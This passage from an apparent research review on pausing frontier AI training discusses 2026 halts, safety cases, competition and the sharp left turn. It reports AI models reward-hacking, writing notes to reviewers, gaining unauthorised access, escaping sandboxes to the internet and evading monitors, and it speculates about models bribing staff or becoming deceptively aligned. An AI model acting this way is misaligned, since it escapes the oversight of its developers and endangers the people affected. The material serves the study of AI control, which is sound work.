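| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
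| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the first version the easiest to achieve but would prefer any of the others. Under a contract, a developer could still refuse to pause and pay the penalty instead. If a pause would cost it $2 billion and the penalty is $500 million, refusing is cheaper. Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising because every company would face the same tests and the auditor would have enough access to check, at least partly, whether the companies complied.

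Companies might not trust one auditor with so much power. If each company chose its own auditor, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. Competitors that agree to pause together might also break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett thought separate agreements with a third party, such as the industry's Frontier Model Forum, might avoid this, but they stressed that they were not antitrust experts. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

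### What the developers halted in 2026

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Signs of reward hacking during a run | The run went back to an earlier checkpoint | Three days of training lost | Changes to the training environments |
| Anthropic, April | Flawed environments outran the reviewers | Changes to reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Repair and new certification |
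| OpenAI, by 20 July | Unwanted actions by a long-running model | Internal access to the model | Not disclosed | New tests, monitoring and user controls |
| OpenAI, after the July attack | The attack, and evidence that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest run | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
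| Anthropic, August | Unauthorised access in cyber tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A new classifier, or manual review |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Break-out tests and repairs |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests of conduct | The public release planned for October | No end date given | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |

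OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's August halts. One was the July attack, and the other was preliminary evidence, unrelated to the attack, that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold.

The threshold gave no advance warning, however. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the alarm went off at the danger line, with no margin. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might already be Critical, and confirmed it on 1 September after further tests. In one, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. In another, which set 20 recent flaws in browser software as targets, it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

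OpenAI held back its largest run while it carried out smaller ones, so that it could study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards before committing to the large run. This resembles Hillebrandt's advice to try new methods at a small scale first. OpenAI called the largest run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so some of the training may have taken place before the hold. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

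OpenAI also introduced a rule for pausing a model's activity at short notice. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. The rule responds to misconduct rather than capability, so it helps only if the misconduct is visible and slow enough for people to interrupt.

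OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack prompted Anthropic to investigate its own systems. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own cyber tests, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, described this as a pause in training unreleased models, but Anthropic reported pausing only some of the training environments.

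During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape an environment. Anthropic had to adapt the version used in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier.

Anthropic disclosed two earlier interventions in the same post. In February its model Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments and continued training. This is close to the procedure Barez and colleagues describe for monitoring a run, but it relied on visible behaviour instead of a measurement inside the network.

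In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month, because it was adding environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic does not say that training itself stopped during the freeze.

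Tests before release had not given OpenAI or Anthropic enough warning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's long-running model failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. Anthropic wrote in September that its audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. Both have since added tests based on what went wrong, which should help catch similar failures but may miss new ones.

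On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In tests modelled on the July attack, Astra never tried to reach forbidden systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried 56% of the time. Later that month OpenAI paused training again after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, adds that an agent had reached a public chatbot during a training task.

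This pause was broader than the one in August. OpenAI said in an announcement quoted by the Press Trust of India that it covered all other training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models. To prepare for resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents used previously unknown flaws to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

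OpenAI judged for itself that it had done enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

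Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had already trained the model, so the decision limited its use but not its capability. The contrast with the earlier Astra shows that good results for one model are weak evidence about its successor.

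InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents. This is the only delay to pretraining among these cases. It may have been a precaution, but the report does not give the reason. No developer has said that it halted a run because measurements showed capability about to rise sharply, which is the kind of halt that a sharp left turn would require.

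### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under an ordinary stopping rule, training continues until a test gives a bad result, whereas under this proposal it would stop unless the developer could make a good enough argument for continuing.

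Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

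OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the company would review a case:

- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
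- A run pauses automatically if staff leave a priority alert unanswered for too long.
- If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

A simple calculation shows what such a case has to establish. Suppose a run contains a million training episodes and the model tries to escape in one out of every 10,000. If the sandbox stops 99% of these attempts and the monitors catch 90% of the rest, the expected number of undetected escapes is

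1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1

This assumes that the sandbox and the monitors fail independently. If the flaw that lets a model escape the sandbox also hides it from the monitors, the expected number is 1. All the figures come from tests on existing checkpoints, so they can go out of date during the run. A developer worried about a sharp rise in capability would need to renew the case as training progressed, showing each time that the safeguards could withstand the model it expected to have by the next review.

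The veto protects against a majority eager to continue, but every veto holder works for the company. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the documents and give auditors enough access to check them. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so they were not yet evidence of how often a senior leader would stop a valuable run.

### Competition and checking that others have stopped

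Whether a lone pause makes the world safer depends on how rivals react. Suppose two companies are each training a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pause for safety work would halve that chance. Treating the two risks as independent, the total is:

| What the companies do | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Both continue | 4.0% |
| One pauses and the other carries on as before | 3.0% |
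| Both pause | 2.0% |
| One pauses, and the other takes the lead and doubles its own risk | 5.0% |

Pausing alone helps unless it raises the rival's risk above about 3%. Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge works only if something like the last row applies. Even where the second row applies, a company might decline to pause because it would bear the whole burden while everyone shared the benefit.

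A developer that pauses briefly loses little ground to its rivals. If the leading models' time horizons double every four months, a rival's would grow by about 8% in two weeks and 27% in six weeks, but almost threefold in six months. The halts of 2026 were therefore short enough for a leading company to take alone, and they do not show that any company would accept a long one. OpenAI nevertheless says in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI used this disadvantage to argue for common standards, so that careful developers would not lose ground.

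A company that would stop if its rivals did also needs to know whether they have stopped. Suppose it values a joint pause at 1 and a pause that its rival secretly ignores at −4, compared with neither company pausing. If q is the probability that the rival really stops, agreeing to pause is worthwhile when

q × 1 − (1 − q) × 4 > 0

or when q is above 80%. At present companies learn of each other's halts mainly from announcements, and sometimes much later. Anthropic disclosed its February rollback only at the end of August.

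Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field, and says that pacing across the field must be legible and verifiable. By 31 August, some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for greater coordination. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, the essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first measure alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company could see whether a training run had really stopped, but they could not stop it without the authority to do so.

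OpenAI's November proposal would tie pauses to measured capability. Before a model crossed an agreed threshold, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with evidence that people could still monitor the model reliably. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for shared limits in an essay eight days earlier. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki warned AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. That warning is a reason to act on a forecast instead of waiting for another incident.

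The proposed measure is perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is a way of expressing the loss from pretraining:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A loss of 2.0 per token gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki acknowledges that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,600. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,000, the models' perplexities are 7.4 and 13.5. The companies could correct for this by agreeing on a text and measuring loss per character.

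Pachocki concedes that perplexity also does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Rules based on training compute have the same weakness. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

The US government has left these decisions to the companies. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, the company informed the administration voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). President Trump rejected calls for guardrails in September, according to Axios. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would break no law. Amodei presented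 legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development on 30 November, and OpenAI published its own plan a few hours later. OpenAI's plan leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

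## What a halt could achieve

If the monitoring works and a developer stops training before a sharp rise in capability, it has a checkpoint, a warning and some time. The value of these depends on what the checkpoint can do, what researchers try during the halt, and what they change before training resumes.

### Where the halt falls

One alignment researcher has analysed the timing of a sharp left turn by comparing three levels of capability. Above the danger level, a model could cause an existential catastrophe. Above the research level, it does science better than people, so it could advance work on alignment. Above the turning level, its alignment can fail as its capabilities generalise. A rough sign that a model has reached the turning level is that it can reason about its own training, which deceptive alignment requires.

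The researcher works through the main cases. Extending the comparison to all six possible orders gives:

| Order, from lowest to highest | Best place to halt | What the halt leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Turn, danger, research | Between turn and danger | A misaligned model too weak for catastrophe, and no help with research |
| Turn, research, danger | Between research and danger | A misaligned model that can do research, whose results people must check |
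| Research, turn, danger | Between research and turn | An aligned research assistant, and a later chance to study the turn safely |
| Research, danger, turn | Between research and danger | An aligned research assistant too weak for catastrophe |
| Danger, research, turn | Between research and turn | An aligned research assistant that could be catastrophic in the wrong hands |
| Danger, turn, research | Before danger | A safe model that neither shows the failure nor helps to solve it |

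If the turn comes well before danger, developers can watch models look aligned and then fail, and can repeat the experiment until they understand it. If the research level comes well before the turn, aligned models can do much of the work before anyone needs a method that survives the turn. Neither applies in the last row. An example would be a model that can use information from the internet to make a known pathogen and organise its release, but can't do any new science.

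The researcher worries most about a world in which all three levels lie close together, near human ability, which would leave very little room for a halt. In the earlier worked example, an alarm level of 10% and the gentler curve gave a warning up to 2.2 doublings of effective compute before the danger line. Suppose the same alarm is used for the turning level, the research level is one doubling below it, and the company tests at every doubling. The halt would then come between 2.2 and 1.2 doublings before the turning level, so the model would never become good enough to help with research, and a wider safety margin would leave it weaker still.

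Developers may be able to make a model less dangerous without reducing its scientific skill. For example, it could be strong at research but poor at dealing with people or at making robust plans. This would only work up to a point, because a model that was good enough at research could learn the skills it lacked. Developers could also put weak models in environments that encourage misalignment, to try to trigger a failure of alignment while it is still harmless.

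A commenter thought that even human-level agents would be safe to study in a simulation that limited them to the knowledge of, say, 1000 BC, because they would not know what a laboratory was. The researcher replied that leading models would probably learn from vast amounts of modern text, and that such a model might persuade or bribe a staff member to connect it to the internet. The July 2026 attack by agents in supposedly isolated environments makes this reply more credible.

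### A model that protects its own goals

The four researchers who broke the scenario into claims have also described what they considered the most promising plan for getting through it. Developers would find a model with beneficial goals before the transition, let it gain situational awareness only once it had those goals, and rely on it to preserve them as it became more capable. The order matters because a model that understood its training while it still had bad goals could become deceptively aligned. At each stage of the search, the developers would respond to what they found:

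- If the model has beneficial goals but no situational awareness, they train it for situational awareness.
- If it has situational awareness but isn't directed towards any goal, they start again.
- If it has undesirable goals or shows early signs of deception, they start again.
- If a capability transition is approaching and the model does not yet have good goals, they start again.

Monitoring and halting belong to the last of these rules. The plan's main attraction is that the methods for finding the model don't have to keep working during the transition. A system with goals has a reason to make sure its later versions share them, so the instrumental pressure that makes a misaligned system resist correction would help the developers if the model was aligned. The model might even refuse to go through a transition it expected to spoil its goals. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom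 the four quote, expected an aligned model that discovered a risky new way of thinking to treat the risk as its own problem to solve.

The four researchers doubt that the search would succeed, partly because deceptively aligned models may greatly outnumber those with good goals. Suppose 5 in 100 candidates have good goals, and the tests reject 90% of the bad candidates and 10% of the good ones. Only about a third of the models that pass would have good goals. To raise that share to 95%, the tests would have to reject all but about one in 400 of the bad candidates. Current methods of interpreting a network mostly reveal low-level details, not complex goals. A forecast of a transition also doesn't show whether the model would be aligned afterwards, so starting again would discard some good models.

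To preserve its goals, the model has to predict how changes in its thinking would change what it wants, and it may lack this skill. People can do this without being good planners, for instance by guessing that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers, and language models can discuss their goals when prompted. The model may therefore gain the skill before it gains general planning ability. But if all capabilities generalise at once, it will gain the skill only during the transition, which is too late. The model might also overlook small changes in its goals, or have too crude an understanding of what people want.

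How exactly goals must be preserved depends on what kind of system the transition produces. A system that maximised a single measure of value would need almost exactly the right measure. The researchers were not convinced that a transition would produce such a system, because humans became better planners without becoming consistent in their preferences. They were also cautious about using human values as evidence that goals survive. Values such as friendship and status may have lasted because selection kept favouring them, rather than because anyone protected them.

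One commenter argued that the plan guards against the wrong failure. The system may keep its old goals, but those goals may never have matched what people wanted outside the situations in training. The helpdesk model, for example, could perfectly preserve its goal of closing tickets. One of the four replied that extending goals correctly is part of preserving them, and that a model that really wanted to help people would ask for feedback when its concepts changed. This reply works only if the developers have already found such a model.

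*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* makes a similar point with the example of a child, who can be forced to behave without adopting the values behind the rules. Another commenter on the plan doubted that a model could have the goal of human flourishing before it understood humans or flourishing. If the commenter is right, the model's goals would be unfinished when its awareness began to grow, and developers would have to check them repeatedly during that period. Developers could do this in short halts at successive checkpoints if they had a test that could tell a good goal from one that only produced good behaviour.

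### Whether anyone would work on the right problem

Soares thinks very little research aims at such a test or at anything else that would survive the transition. In a follow-up to his 2022 post, he discussed research plans in imagined conversations with their proponents, and warned that he might be misrepresenting them. He concluded that most plans either avoid the transition or assume that it won't happen.

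One of these plans is to train a second network to report what the main system knows, so that gradient descent can remove deceptive thoughts as they form. Soares objects that the main system's new abilities may not come from gradient descent, and that the system may start to think in concepts the second network can't read. A second network that could still read those concepts would have to be very capable itself, and developers would then need a way to keep its reports honest through its own transition.

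He supports work on interpreting neural networks but thinks it would solve the central problem only under three conditions. The tools would have to work on difficult concepts after the turn, the system would have to be designed so that it is easy to aim at a chosen goal, and researchers would have to understand the system well enough to aim it. As an easier exercise, he imagines an AGI that reliably makes as much diamond as possible once its capabilities have generalised. He says nobody knows how to build even this, although diamond is far easier to define than honesty.

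Soares summarised his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". He would be more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent approaches, even if he expected each one to fail. If each had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 87% with a hundred approaches, but less than 10% with five. A halt would help much less if it only gave the same few people more time. Soares estimated that the theoretical work he considered relevant would take about a century at the pace of the previous decade.

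Researchers who doubt that a sharp left turn will happen see no gap in their plans, and Soares's list of promising work reflects his own judgement. Still, a halt would give researchers time to make a well-behaved model much more capable and see whether it keeps behaving well, an experiment that Jagadeesh and colleagues did not run.

### The case against stopping

Some researchers think a halt would damage alignment research. One critic of pauses, writing when GPT-4 was among the leading models, argued that alignment work depends on building a system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and that a pause would restrict this to systems developers could already control fairly well. The critic compared a pause to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general system to experiment on and mostly wrote theory, much of which the critic considered irrelevant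 to modern networks. The critic also doubted that alignment research could flourish while capability research stood still, because human-feedback training had made models both better behaved and more useful.

Schreiber and Goldstein saw emergent misalignment reliably only in their largest models, which partly supports this. But a halt in 2026 would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4, and a ban on further scaling need not stop experiments on existing models. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the objection that safety work is best done just before dangerous AI arrives, so developers should get as close as possible and then stop. This supports a late halt, but developers would have to measure very accurately how close they are.

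A pause could also make the next jump in capabilities larger. The same critic noted that the computation a given sum buys had been doubling every two and a half years, a rate that would multiply it by 16 in ten years. If developers stopped training while chips kept improving, and the pause then ended all at once, they could train a much more capable model in a single step. During the pause, work might also move to secret laboratories or to countries with weaker rules.

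*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that extra compute need not make capability rise faster. In its scenario, an AI laboratory's compute quadruples in a year. If the laboratory normally spends half its compute on capability research, then after starting a year late it can follow the original path at the original speed with only an eighth of its compute, which frees three-eighths for safety. Capability would leap only if the laboratory spent this surplus on capability research, so a rule for resuming would have to limit the size of each step.

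Rivals limit how long a halt can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower whose compute keeps growing during a pause. It assumes the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up. After both have paused for 24 months, the catch-up time falls to about 5.7 months, so breaking the agreement becomes more tempting the longer it lasts. A leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it.

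Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts most of these difficulties and still supports restraint. He argues that if there are realistic situations in which humanity survives only by slowing down, a policy of never slowing down is a plan to die in those situations. He would apply safety standards before each new level of capability, with a procedure for either approving or refusing the next step, rather than have one long pause followed by a return to the race. Alignment research on real systems would continue throughout, much of it done by AI. This answers much of the complaint about lost feedback, although researchers could still study only the models developers were allowed to build.

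Carlsmith thinks an international halt based on control of chips might hold for a few years, but probably not for decades, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a secret project needs. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years. If it falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the project could catch up in about 15 months. A halt of a few years would be too short for the plan that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which is to enhance human intelligence and let the smarter people solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade.

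The two sides disagree most about the danger of enforcement. The critic put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1% to 2%, and the risk that a successfully enforced global pause would lead to tyranny at roughly 30% to 40%. On those estimates, almost no improvement in alignment could justify a global pause. An opponent replied that treaties had largely contained nuclear weapons without creating a world government. Carlsmith also considers concentrated power one of the main dangers of international restraint. He is less worried about national regulation, because an agency can approve or refuse an AI system without controlling one, just as aviation regulators certify aircraft without building them.

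International approval could also leak a developer's most valuable methods. Inspectors may need to see these methods to judge whether the next step is safe, and a rival government might learn them from the inspectors and use them in a secret project. An agreement that stopped everyone, with no approval process, would avoid this risk, but it would give nobody a way to resume safely.

### What should change before training resumes

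A halt may do nothing except delay. If the developer later resumes with the same method and safeguards, moving to a stronger model is as dangerous as before. Gan separates the hazard of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the hazard of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on the size of the advance. A pause without safety research leaves the hazard of the next advance unchanged and adds months in which existing models can do harm, though it might still give governments time to prepare.

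How much safety research achieves in the time is the main unknown. Gan's scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering. To keep the risk of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month, researchers would have to halve the hazard of the final model 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, that takes at least 17.2 months. Development would last 18 months at full speed, and competition allows a further 12, for a total of 30. If a is the productivity of safety research relative to the scenario's estimate, meeting both limits requires

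17.2 / a ≤ 30

so a must be at least 0.57. At half the estimated productivity, no schedule would meet both limits. If productivity is just high enough for a policy of safety research first and development afterwards, that policy reduces the risk of catastrophe over the whole period from 75% to 8%. Nobody has measured the real productivity, so these figures show how much depends on it and are not forecasts.

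A halt is more valuable if researchers use it to run a test that could change their decision. For example, they could give a contained copy of the checkpoint a lasting memory, or train it further in one skill, and compare its behaviour before and after. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment would fail at the next step, and the test detects 80% of such failures and raises a false alarm for 20% of sound models. The chance of failure then falls to about 10% if the model passes and rises to about 63% if it does not, in which case the developer should not continue with the same method.

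The developer then has to change something, such as the rewards or the data, and show that the change worked. Anthropic's rollback in February 2026 ended this way. But repeated attempts can mislead. If a method no better than the old one passes a test 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent variations will pass. A developer should therefore keep some tests unused until the repair is finished, preferably held by outsiders. It should also put the old method through the same tests to confirm that they still detect the original failure.

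The order of the three capability levels determines what further evidence a developer can get. If the turn comes before the model is dangerous, researchers can take a contained model through the turn and require that it still behave well afterwards. If the model becomes dangerous first, that experiment is too risky. Researchers would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as good behaviour in smaller models through a series of increasingly large capability gains, agreement between a model's behaviour and readings of its internal goals, and safeguards strong enough to contain the next model even if its alignment fails. Such evidence would justify one limited step and another round of tests, but not a return to unrestricted training.

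Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to demand proof of safety, because waiting is risky too. He puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year and the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove these risks, another year's delay is worthwhile for the average person only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points, and for civilisation only if it lowers it by more than 0.1 points. Suppose the AI risk starts at 20% and each year of research removes a quarter of what remains. Delay is then worthwhile for seven years by the first standard and fourteen by the second. If research stops reducing the risk, further delay is no longer worthwhile, however high the remaining risk is.

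These calculations assume that everyone has stopped. Carlsmith expects the standard for continuing to change if unapproved projects are catching up, so a careful developer might reasonably resume training on weaker evidence than it would otherwise accept.
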